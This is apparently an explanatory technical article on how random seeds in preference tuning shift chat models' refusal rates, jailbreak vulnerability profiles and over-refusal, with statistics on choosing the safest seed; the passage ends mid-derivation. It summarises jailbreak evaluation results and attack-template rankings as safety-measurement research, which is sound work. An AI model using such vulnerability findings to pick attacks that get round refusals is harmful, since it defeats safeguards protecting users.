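# Reducing Seed-Dependent Safety Variance in Preference Tuning: Seed Selection, Checkpoint Averaging and Ensembling

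## Preference tuning, random seeds and how safety is measured

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a chat model. The model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as better. Among other things, it learns which requests to refuse. The training software uses random numbers, for instance to shuffle the examples, and a number called the seed determines those numbers. If only the seed changes, the finished model may refuse a somewhat different set of requests.

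OpenAI gave an early public description of the wider effect in a thread from its ChatGPT account on X, which Search Engine Roundtable dates to 8 December 2023. The company was responding to complaints that GPT-4, then its leading model, had grown "lazy". CIO Dive reported that the company wrote that training chat models "is not a clean industrial process" and that runs on the same datasets could produce models "noticeably different in personality, writing style, refusal behavior" and more. The thread included no figures and did not separate the effect of the seed from that of other differences between runs. Measurements came later, mostly from small open models.

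### From base model to tuned model

Training starts with a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a very large body of text. A base model continues the text it is given and does not consistently answer or refuse requests. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate good answers to sample prompts, including refusals of harmful prompts, before preference tuning begins.

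In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published the data, code and settings of such a pipeline, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. About 111,000 of their roughly 939,000 fine-tuning prompts concern safety or other requests that the model should decline. After supervised fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 93.1 on a set of safety tests, compared with 74.7 when the safety data was left out. Preference tuning lowered the average from 93.1 to 87.2, while the model's overall score rose by about four points. Safety also fell at this stage in the 70-billion and 405-billion versions. Much of the refusal behaviour therefore comes from supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning can weaken it as well as strengthen it.

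Preference tuning has two main methods. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes as a sequence of steps. People, or another model, compare pairs of answers. A reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with one new layer that outputs a single number, learns to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model towards higher scores. The algorithm tries to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty. This penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned starting model. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable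 only on answers like those it learned from.

Rafailov and colleagues' own method, DPO, drops the separate reward model. They start from a known result: the best possible solution to the RLHF problem gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). Turn that equation round and the reward becomes β times the log of the ratio between new and old probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the preference pairs:

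$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(x, y_w) - \beta\,\Delta_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

where Δ stands for the log ratio between new and old probabilities:

$$\Delta_\theta(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

In this formula, x is a prompt, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. 𝒟 is the dataset of these triples and |𝒟| is its size, so the loss L is an average over the dataset. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, assigns to answer y given prompt x. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. β is the positive constant from the penalty above. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1.

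At the first step the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logs are 0, and the loss on every pair is −log 0.5, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the bracket equals 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss falls as the gap between the log ratios widens on the training pairs. It sets no target for a jailbreak (a prompt that wraps a harmful request in a disguise or trick) that resembles none of those pairs, so two runs can reach similar losses and respond to it differently.

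### Where randomness enters

The most obvious source of variance between seeds is the order of the examples. In DPO, how strongly each pair changes the weights depends on how well the model already ranks that pair. All pairs have equal influence at the start, but a pair's influence fades once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin. A refusal example therefore changes the model differently if it comes early than if it comes after thousands of others. In the experiments in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), the post-training seed sets only the order of the examples.

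Other set-ups add more sources of randomness. Many developers leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra matrices. In the most common kind, the matrices come in pairs, and one matrix in each pair starts with random values. A reward model's new output layer also needs starting values. Dropout switches off a new random part of the network at each training step.

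Reinforcement learning adds a source of randomness that DPO on a fixed dataset lacks. In each round of PPO, the model samples its own answers and learns from their scores, so chance in the sampling changes the training data and therefore the model, which then samples from different probabilities. In The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*, an OpenAI developer known as Roon gives reinforcement learning as one reason a model's character shifts between runs on the same data. DPO can pick up some of the same randomness if the developer generates new answer pairs for each run. Lambert and colleagues built part of their preference data from their own fine-tuned model's answers, but they generated these before preference tuning began, so a second run can reuse them.

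Two runs with the same seed can still diverge. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 gives 1, but 10^20 + (−10^20 + 1) gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding. A graphics processor (GPU) splits large sums among thousands of threads, whose partial results can arrive in a different order each time. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) describes deep learning's sensitivity to this effect as sometimes extreme. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) identifies the software's automatic choice of algorithms as another cause of divergence, and cites earlier work in which flipping one bit of one starting weight led to a very different final model.

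Chang and colleagues did two short post-training runs with the same base model and seed, and the losses matched for two steps but diverged at the third. In pretraining, runs from one seed differed in almost all their weight tensors after a single step, though by only a few parts in a million. The final weights of a complete rerun on the team's own hardware were 94.4% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. Developers can force deterministic operations, but *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) points out that this works only within one type of GPU, and that models trained on two types can match in accuracy and still give very different predictions. A developer who finds a good run should therefore keep the weights, because rerunning with the same seed may not reproduce the model.

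### Post-training, pretraining and sampling seeds

Writers on this subject use "seed" for at least three things. Two of these are the post-training seed and the pretraining seed. The post-training seed fixes the controlled randomness of fine-tuning. It often covers both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, as in Chang and colleagues' models, and in those cases variation across seeds can't be attributed to preference tuning alone. The pretraining seed fixes the initial weights and the data order when someone trains the base model from scratch, so a developer who tunes an existing base model cannot vary it.

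The sampling seed controls the random choices made when a finished model generates text. Chat systems normally choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same model may therefore refuse a request once and grant it the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four finished models on 876 harmful prompts at several temperatures and sampling seeds. The model's decision, as classified by a judge, changed at least once for 18–28% of prompts, depending on the model. Some decisions changed even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. Larsen attributes these changes to GPU arithmetic and errors by the judge.

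Measuring the effect of a training seed requires separating it from sampling noise. If two identical models comply with each of 300 harmful prompts 10% of the time, then with one answer per prompt, each model's measured compliance rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a four-point gap between two training seeds would be weak evidence of a real difference. Chang and colleagues therefore collected 20 answers per prompt from every model. Sampling at temperature zero also removes most of the noise, but many users never encounter that setting. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that the randomness of training and of generation compound at ordinary temperatures.

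### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Studies in this area usually measure safety by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful or jailbreak prompts that a model complies with. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Lower is better for both. Test sets for over-refusal contain harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

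A hypothetical example shows why a report needs both numbers. Suppose a developer trains three models that differ only in the seed and tests each on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 20 of 200 | 10% | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| Seed 2 | 8 of 200 | 4% | 50 of 200 | 25% |
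| Seed 3 | 12 of 200 | 6% | 10 of 200 | 5% |

Seed 2 has the lowest attack success rate, but it also refuses a quarter of harmless prompts. The developer could have got a similar result by making any of the models refuse more often, and a model that refused everything would score 0%. Seed 3 is more interesting because it answers fewer harmful prompts than seed 1 without refusing more harmless ones. If researchers report only attack success rate for a fix for seed variance, the fix could be moving models along the trade-off between harmful answers and needless refusals without improving them.

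Both rates also depend on which judge labels the responses and how the labels are defined. Most studies use another language model as the judge, but their definitions differ. Larsen labels refusals, partial answers and full compliance separately, while Chang and colleagues count every response that is not a refusal. Their judge, the WildGuard classifier, misses many refusals on jailbreak prompts. It gave an average non-refusal rate of 0.528, which an audit of its labels reduced to 0.278. Absolute rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Comparing seeds under one judge is more reliable, although the judge could still create a false difference if it misreads one model's style of refusal more often than another's.

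### A claim about a model and a claim about a recipe

A developer trains, tests and ships one model, which is a single draw from the distribution of models that the same recipe (the data, settings and procedure) could have produced. If the recipe's attack success rate averages 10% across seeds, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and a roughly bell-shaped spread, about one run in six will have a rate above 13%. Users of a model from one of those runs face that higher rate, whatever the recipe's average.

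Published research is usually about the training recipe rather than a single trained model. When researchers propose a new way of tuning, others will run it with their own seeds. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make this distinction for BERT, an older language model from Google, calling the single trained model an artifact and the recipe a procedure. They released 25 versions of BERT that differ in initial weights and data order so that researchers could study the procedure. They want to know its expected performance over seeds, which can be estimated by training several models and averaging their results. A single run also gives an estimate, but doesn't show how far off it might be. The error can change conclusions. When Chang and colleagues compared pretraining datasets using one finished model for each, 23.4% of comparisons came out in the opposite order to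 the averages over six models.

*DACE* (2026) presents a safety-training method that pits an attacking model against a defending one. It compares this method with a rival, training each from three seeds on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but most of its other results come from a single run. The main differences in safety between the two methods were ten to a hundred times larger than the spread between seeds, so three runs are probably enough to support them for that model. The differences in compliance with harmless requests were within the spread, and the paper does not rank the methods on this measure. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the paper gives no estimate for its other two models.

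A developer can decide whether to ship a finished model by testing it thoroughly, provided that they have something better to ship if the test goes badly. Seed selection, checkpoint averaging and ensembling are three possible ways to get a better model, but no study appears to have compared all three on how much safety varies between seeds in preference tuning.

- Seed selection means training several models with different seeds and keeping the one that scores best on a selection set of test prompts, then checking it on a separate audit set.
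- Checkpoint averaging means averaging the weights of several saved models into one, which goes by the name of a model soup when the ingredients come from separate training runs.
- Ensembling means combining several models without merging their weights: either several reward models whose joint score guides training or the choice of answers, or several finished models whose answers or token probabilities the system combines in use.

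## How much safety varies between seeds, and where the variation comes from

A fix for seed variance can remove only the variation that seeds cause. Chang and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of this variation in preference-tuned models, training 150 of them. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of small models that covers 25 pretraining datasets, or data recipes. For each recipe, DataDecide has three 1-billion-parameter base models, each trained on 100 billion tokens with a different pretraining seed. The team post-trained each of these 75 base models twice, once with each of two post-training seeds, using supervised fine-tuning on the Tülu 3 data followed by DPO on about 378,000 preference pairs. Only about 4% of the pairs reuse safety prompts from the fine-tuning data, so most of the preference data did not directly concern refusals.

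Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times at temperature 1, and the WildGuard classifier labeled each answer as a refusal or non-refusal. The attack success rate is the average non-refusal rate.

### The size of the seed effect

After correcting for the judge's errors, the team attributed 49% of the variance in this rate to the data recipe (95% interval 12–70%), 32% to the base model within its recipe (16–59%) and 19% to the post-training seed (11–37%). The intervals are wide because there are only 25 recipes. A developer who has already chosen a base model can't change the recipe or the pretraining run, but can still change the post-training seed.

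Shares of variance don't tell a developer how many percentage points are at stake. For a rough conversion, one can start from the typical distance between a single model's rate and its recipe's average, which is 3.44 points. Only the base model and the post-training seed contribute to that distance, and they account for 32 and 19 parts of the variance, so the seed's part is 19/51:

$$\sigma_{\mathrm{post}} \approx \sqrt{3.44^2 \times \tfrac{19}{51}} \approx \sqrt{4.41} \approx 2.1$$

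Here σ_post is the standard deviation, in percentage points, that comes from the post-training seed. The calculation mixes two scales, because the 3.44 points come from WildGuard's raw labels and the 19 and 32 come from corrected rates. This matters little, since the raw labels give shares of 18% and 31%, and the paper's analysis of those labels also gives 2.1 points. On the raw-label scale, the base model contributes a standard deviation of 2.7 points and the recipe contributes 3.5. Randomness in the sampled answers adds only 0.15 points, because each average covers more than 60,000 answers.

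However, WildGuard misses many refusals, so the raw scale exaggerates the percentage-point differences between seeds. The audit's correction lowers the average from 52.8% to 27.8%. If the differences between seeds shrink in the same proportion, the standard deviation is about 1.1 points.

When two copies of one base model are tuned on the same examples in different orders, the gap between their scores on the raw scale has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.1, or about 3 points. If the gaps are normally distributed, about one pair in twenty would differ by more than 6 points. A developer who trains several seeds to find a safe one is choosing among models that vary by about this much.

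### Changing only the preference-tuning seed

The post-training seed in the 150 models covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so preference tuning alone may account for less than 2.1 points. Chang and colleagues isolated the effect of DPO in a smaller test. They ran DPO with three seeds on one fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and repeated the seed 1 run without changing anything. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused.

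| Test set | Seed 1 | Seed 1, repeated | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain harmful requests | 64.6 | 65.0 | 61.6 | 62.8 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | 55.6 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 50.9 |
| StrongREJECT, harmful | 91.2 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 89.9 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful | 71.6 | 71.1 | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| WildJailbreak, mixed | 52.9 | 52.8 | 46.6 | 48.1 |
| XSTest, mixed | 40.5 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
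| OR-Bench-Hard, harmless | 37.3 | 36.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |

The largest gap between seeds ranged from 2.8 points on StrongREJECT to 7.6 on OR-Bench-Hard. Repeating seed 1 changed the refusal rate by at most 1.6 points, so the order of the preference pairs alone can shift it by several points. Three seeds on one model are too few for a reliable standard deviation, but this is the most direct evidence about preference tuning itself.

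Seed 1 refused the most on every test set, harmful or harmless. It would look safest if only attack success rate were measured, but it also refused 6 to 8 points more of OR-Bench-Hard's harmless requests than the other seeds did. The same tendency appears in twelve of the team's 1B models, which come from three base models with four post-training seeds each. Among copies of one base model, the non-refusal rates on jailbreaks and on harmless prompts tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of about 0.7 in the published rates. For example, the four copies of one base model answered between 46.9% and 51.2% of jailbreaks and between 56.6% and 64.2% of harmless prompts. Some of this correlation may come from WildGuard, since a style of refusal that it misclassifies would raise both rates. If the rest is real, a good part of the variance in attack success rate between seeds is variance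 in how readily a model refuses any request, harmful or harmless.

Variation in over-refusal, though, comes mainly from the base model rather than the seed. Across the 150 models, the base model accounts for 72% of the variance on harmless prompts, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, while the seed accounts for 16%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Two models from separate pretraining runs on the same data can therefore differ noticeably in over-refusal after identical tuning.

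The team later retrained the twelve models with the same seeds but divided the work among the GPUs differently, which changes the order in which numbers are added and therefore the rounding. Each model's average non-refusal rate on jailbreaks changed by less than one point, so at this stage of training, rounding matters much less than the order of the examples.

### Which jailbreaks succeed

Two models can have the same attack success rate but fail on different prompts. Chang and colleagues therefore recorded each model's non-refusal rate on every prompt. They call this set of rates the model's vulnerability profile, and they correlated the profiles of each pair of models. A correlation of 1 means that the two models' rates rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, even if one model is weaker overall. Rates based on twenty answers per prompt are noisy, so they divided each correlation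 by an estimate of how well the two models' profiles would correlate with repeat measurements of the same models.

Copies of the same base model with different post-training seeds had an average correlation of 0.984. Models that shared only a data recipe averaged 0.811, and models from different recipes averaged 0.779. This order held in all 25 recipes. The prompts that break a model are so characteristic of its pretraining run that 50 random prompts were enough to match a copy to another copy of the same base model, out of 75 candidate runs, 98% of the time.

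The post-training seed accounts for a fifth of the variance in the average rate but hardly changes the profile, because a new seed mostly makes a model a little more or less compliant across many prompts at once, and the correlation ignores overall level. In 75% of the cases where one copy answered a prompt at least 90% of the time, the other did too. But in only one of 240,825 comparisons between copies did one answer at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%. Most of the disagreements are on prompts near a threshold, so anyone combining several such copies cannot expect one to refuse reliably where another reliably complies.

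The ranking of attacks follows the same pattern. HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks use attack templates, fixed texts that can wrap many harmful requests. The team tested 91 of them. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just a recipe. Each template's score is based on 5 to 24 prompts, so sampling noise explains some of the changes. Even when one template led another by 10 to 20 points, the order reversed in 25.3% of pairs from different pretraining runs, compared with 2.2% of copies of one run.

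Reusing the pretraining seed, which fixes both the initial weights and the data order, did little to reproduce these weaknesses. The team pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed. After post-training, models from different runs of that seed had an average correlation of 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds of the same recipe and far below the 0.985 for copies of one base model. Runs that shared only the initial weights or only the data order with another run showed no increase in correlation. Rounding differences had made each rerun close to a new model. Post-training was much more repeatable. When the team retrained the twelve models with the same post-training seeds, their profiles matched the originals as closely as sampling noise allowed.

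The pretraining run matters most only while the safety data stays the same. In another experiment, the team replaced Tülu 3's safety examples with the same number from other public datasets. Models with the same base but different safety data had a correlation of 0.558, well below the 0.811 for different runs with the same data. Almost all of the drop came from prompts in WildJailbreak, whose training prompts are part of Tülu 3's safety data. Changing the safety data may therefore change which weaknesses a model has much more than changing the seed does.

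### How far to trust the judge

Two of the paper's authors labelled a sample of answers to jailbreaks by hand, without seeing WildGuard's labels. WildGuard correctly labelled 98% of the real non-refusals, but only 53% of the answers it labelled as non-refusals were real ones.

A second set of human labels, on four models, gives some reason to doubt comparisons between seeds as well. For two copies of one base model, WildGuard's non-refusal rate was higher for seed 1 (49.3% vs. 45.3%), but the rate from human labels was higher for seed 2 (28.6% vs. 26.7%). For two copies of another base model, WildGuard and the humans agreed on the order. Each model had fewer than 300 usable answers, so the reversal could easily be chance, but a gap of a few points under a single judge is still not enough to rank two seeds.

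Chang and colleagues repeated the main analysis with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard. The standard deviation due to the seed fell only slightly, from 2.1 to 1.8 points, while the standard deviation due to the recipe fell from 3.5 to 1.7. This made the base model the largest source of variance, at 49%. The estimate of about two points for the seed therefore depends less on the choice of classifier than the ranking of the sources does.

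### Ordinary fine-tuning and answer sampling

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a larger range, but for ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. The researchers trained adapters for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets with safety questions removed. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and tested every checkpoint on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. The share of requests fulfilled varied most across seeds for Llama after four passes through the Dolly dataset, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82.

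This nine-point range probably overstates the seed's effect. It seems to come from the tests at temperature 0.7, so it would include sampling noise. With one answer to each of 440 requests and a rate near 0.78, that noise alone has a standard error of up to 2 points, so five identical models could span more than 4 points. The paper also singles out this range as the widest among many combinations of model, dataset, number of passes and temperature. Still, some of the spread remained at temperature zero. The result shows that the seed can affect safety even when the training data isn't about safety, but it doesn't measure how much safety varies under preference tuning.

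The flips Larsen found come from answer sampling alone, so they don't measure how two trained models would differ. The share of prompts whose label changed between sampling seeds rose from 5–12% at temperature 0 to 13–24% at temperature 1. The instability was concentrated in a few kinds of request. In his detailed analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright-related prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

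For a single prompt, sampling noise is a bigger problem than seed noise. In Chang and colleagues' data, sampling accounts for 6.4% of the variation across prompts in one model's profile, even with 20 answers per prompt, while the post-training seed accounts for 1.5%. Averaging over thousands of prompts removes nearly all of the sampling noise, but it does not remove a seed's overall shift towards refusing or complying, because that shift affects many prompts in the same direction. Collecting more answers and using more prompts therefore measures one model more accurately, but does not show how a model trained with another seed would behave.

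### When the seed matters less than the method

Suppose that a researcher compares two tuning methods on the same base model, with n seeds for each. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, seed noise gives the difference in average attack success rate a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

With σ = 2.1 points, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 3.0 points with one seed per method and 1.7 with three. As a rough guide, seed noise becomes an unlikely explanation once the gap reaches about 6 points with one seed per method, or about 3.5 points with three. The three-seed threshold is somewhat higher if the researcher estimates σ from those same runs.

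Many changes to post-training have effects well above this threshold. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data, the average non-refusal rate on jailbreaks for their main recipe fell from 49% to 25%. In Ai2's released versions of OLMo 2 1B, which they also tested, the rate was 24.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 38.7% after DPO, so the whole preference stage raised it by about 14 points. In *DACE*, the safety difference was also well above the threshold but the difference on harmless requests was not, so seed noise can be negligible for one measure and still large enough to decide the result on another in the same experiment.

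The same reasoning helps in reading papers that use a single seed. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion, using seed 42 throughout their main experiments. Their strongest version cut the average rate of unsafe answers on three broader benchmarks from 26.3% to 0.1%, but raised over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 74%. Only an extraordinary seed effect could explain either change. They also added matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to the training data. Over-refusal on new harmless prompts of this kind then fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, and refusal of the harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The 29-point improvement is probably real, but the 4-point drop in refusal of harmful prompts is small enough that another seed might erase or double it. Nobody has measured σ for this model and training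 method, so these comparisons with seed noise are approximate.

Single runs can mislead when the effect is small. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every combination of model and dataset, whatever the seed. A higher sampling temperature also raised average harmfulness for the Llama models, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher using one seed could have reached the opposite conclusion.

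More post-training seeds on one base model don't help with every question. If a researcher wants to know how a pretraining recipe behaves in general, the squared standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_B\,n_P}$$

where σ_B and σ_P are the standard deviations for the base model and the post-training seed, n_B is the number of base models, and n_P is the number of post-training seeds for each. Chang and colleagues estimate a standard error of 2.93 points for one base model with four post-training seeds, and 2.43 for two base models with one seed each. Tuning the same base model again cannot average out the peculiarities of its pretraining run.

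### Why training leaves safety undetermined

The DPO loss doesn't fully determine how a model responds to prompts unlike its training pairs. Many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, and the data doesn't determine which of them training reaches. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. The observation is older than chat models. Chang and colleagues cite D'Amour and colleagues (2022) for models that differ only in the seed and reach nearly equal accuracy, yet disagree on individual predictions. They cite McCoy and colleagues (2020) for the related finding that such models generalise differently to data unlike their training data.

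A toy model shows how this can happen with refusals. Let w be 1 if a prompt contains an alarming word such as "kill", and 0 otherwise. Let h be 1 if the prompt asks for something harmful, and 0 otherwise. The model refuses with probability σ(aw + bh − 2), where σ is the logistic function and training adjusts a and b. Suppose every harmful prompt in the training data contains an alarming word and no harmless prompt does. Then w equals h for every training prompt, so the training loss depends only on a + b. The table shows how often three models with a + b = 4 refuse.

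| Weights | Harmful training prompt | Jailbreak without alarming words | "How do I kill a process?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 4, b = 0 | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| a = 2, b = 2 | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| a = 0, b = 4 | 88% | 88% | 12% |

All three models have the same loss, but the one with a = 0 is better on both kinds of unseen prompt. The evidence from the small models suggests that much of the variation between post-training seeds is a trade-off between safety and over-refusal, but one run can also be better than another on both.

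In this toy model, w and h are equal, so each training example changes a and b by the same amount. The difference a − b therefore stays at its base-model value, whatever the order of the examples. If the developer adds a few examples in which w and h differ, the order begins to matter, because each example's effect depends on the model's state at that point in training. A real network is much more complicated, but the toy model is consistent with the finding that models inherit most of their pattern of weaknesses from the pretraining run and that the post-training seed adds a smaller change.

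Chang and colleagues point to related evidence from Lu and colleagues (2026), who compared branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of their tokens. The branches showed similar refusal behavior after supervised fine-tuning but different refusal behavior after the full post-training process, which was identical for every branch. Differences between base models can therefore stay hidden until a later stage of training. The relative influence of pretraining and fine-tuning varies between settings, though. In families of BERT models, changing the fine-tuning seed added more disagreement on task predictions than changing the pretraining seed did.

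### Larger models and reinforcement learning

The largest models that Chang and colleagues trained have about 1 billion parameters, and the spread between seeds showed no consistent trend with size that could be extended to larger models. At each size, they tuned three base models from one recipe with four post-training seeds each. The average non-refusal rates of the twelve models spanned about 6 points at 150 million parameters, 14 at 300 million and 6 at 1 billion. Larger models may also refuse far more reliably, and a standard deviation of 2 points is not a sensible estimate for a model that complies with 1% of harmful requests. The spread could still matter for such models, because a seed with a 2% compliance rate would produce four times as many harmful answers as one with a 0.5% rate.

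The team also stopped after DPO, without running the two reinforcement-learning stages in OLMo 2's recipe. PPO learns from randomly sampled answers, so its runs could diverge more than DPO runs on a reshuffled dataset. OpenAI's remark about its training runs suggests that the variation persists in larger commercial models, but doesn't show how large it is. The 2.1-point estimate is therefore a starting assumption for small models tuned with DPO. A developer working with a larger model or with PPO would have to measure the spread from several runs.

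## Training several seeds and keeping the safest

Seed selection doesn't change the training method, and anyone who has trained several runs to measure the spread between seeds already has the candidates. The main difficulty is that luck affects every test score, and it has usually helped the top-scoring model more than the others.

### The procedure

1. Before training, fix the recipe, the number of seeds k, the selection set, the audit set and the rule for choosing. The rule should cap over-refusal as well as rank the models by attack success rate.
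2. Train k models from the same starting model, changing only the seed, and save the weights of each.
3. Test every model on the selection set with the same prompts, sampling settings and judge.
4. Keep the model with the lowest attack success rate among those under the cap.
5. Test that model once on the audit set and report this second score.

The developer does not use the audit to choose a seed. If the developer rejects the winner because of its audit score and promotes the runner-up, the audit set has become a second selection set, and the runner-up needs a new audit with fresh prompts. An audit also reveals more failures if it includes kinds of attack that the selection set lacks. If both sets contain the same kinds, the audit corrects only for luck in the winner's selection score.

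The safety tests have to come after preference tuning. That stage can change refusals a lot, so the model that was safest after supervised fine-tuning may not be the safest at the end.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

Let t_i be the true attack success rate of seed i, meaning its average over an unlimited supply of prompts like those in the selection set. The measured rate is s_i = t_i + e_i, where e_i is noise. Suppose that the true rates follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_t, and that the noise is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ_e. The measured rates then have the standard deviation

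$$\sigma_s = \sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Let c_k be the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. By symmetry, the lowest of k measured rates is on average c_k σ_s below μ, and this difference is the apparent gain from selection.

Only part of it is real. A low measured rate could come from a low true rate or from lucky noise, and for normal variables the best guess divides the credit in proportion to the variances:

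$$\mathbb{E}[t_i \mid s_i] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_s^2}\,(s_i - \mu)$$

Putting the winner's average distance into this equation gives the real gain, and the rest of the distance is inflation:

$$\text{real gain} = \frac{\sigma_t^2\, c_k}{\sigma_s} \qquad\qquad \text{inflation} = \frac{\sigma_e^2\, c_k}{\sigma_s}$$

The real share of the winner's lead is therefore σ_t²/σ_s², whatever the number of seeds. The rest is inflation, which statisticians call the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the same result for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best rewrite. It connects the result to the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected animals' advantage their offspring will inherit.

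For example, five seeds might have a true spread of 2.1 points (the estimate for small models tuned with supervised fine-tuning and DPO) and an attack success rate near 28%. With one answer to each of n prompts, the noise has a standard deviation of √(0.28 × 0.72/n). For 200 prompts this is 3.2 points, which makes σ_s 3.8 points. Since c_5 is 1.16, the selected seed appears to be 4.4 points safer than the recipe's average, but only 1.3 of those points are real. With 3,000 prompts, the noise falls to 0.8 points and the apparent gain is 2.6 points, of which 2.3 are real. The table extends the example to other numbers of seeds.

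| Seeds trained | c_k | Real gain, 200 prompts | Apparent gain, 200 prompts | Real gain, 3,000 prompts | Apparent gain, 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 |

Starting from 5 seeds and 200 test prompts, increasing the prompts to 3,000 improves the safety of the selected seed more than increasing the seeds to 20. The apparent gain is misleading here because it is largest with many seeds and few prompts.

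The example somewhat overstates the gain from picking the safest seed, because it combines a spread from WildGuard's raw labels with an average from corrected ones. With the corrected spread of roughly 1.1 points, picking the safest of five seeds appears to gain 3.9 points when measured on 200 prompts, but the real gain is only 0.4. With 3,000 prompts, the apparent gain is 1.6 points and the real gain is 1.0.

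The example also assumes separate prompts for each seed, which makes the noise larger than it needs to be. The noise has two sources: which prompts happen to be in the set, and which answers the model happens to sample. If p_j is the model's chance of complying with prompt j and p is the average of these chances, the variance splits exactly:

$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}[p_j(1-p_j)] + \mathrm{Var}(p_j)$$

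The last term comes from the choice of prompts. When every seed answers the same prompts, an unusually hard set raises all the scores together and doesn't change the ranking. Copies of one base model tend to fail on the same prompts, so nearly all of this term cancels when they are compared. If the term makes up half of the noise variance, picking the best of five seeds tested on the same 200 prompts appears to gain 3.6 points, of which 1.7 are real. With separate prompts for each seed, the apparent gain is 4.4 points and the real gain is 1.3. Twenty answers to each prompt would cut the other half of the noise variance by a factor of twenty and bring the real gain close to its ceiling of c_k σ_t, which is 2.4 points here.

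Selection narrows the spread between final models less than one might hope. Suppose that many developers each train five seeds and keep the best. The true rates of their chosen models have the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(t_{\mathrm{win}}) = \sigma_t^2\left[1 - \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_s^2}\,(1 - v_k)\right]$$

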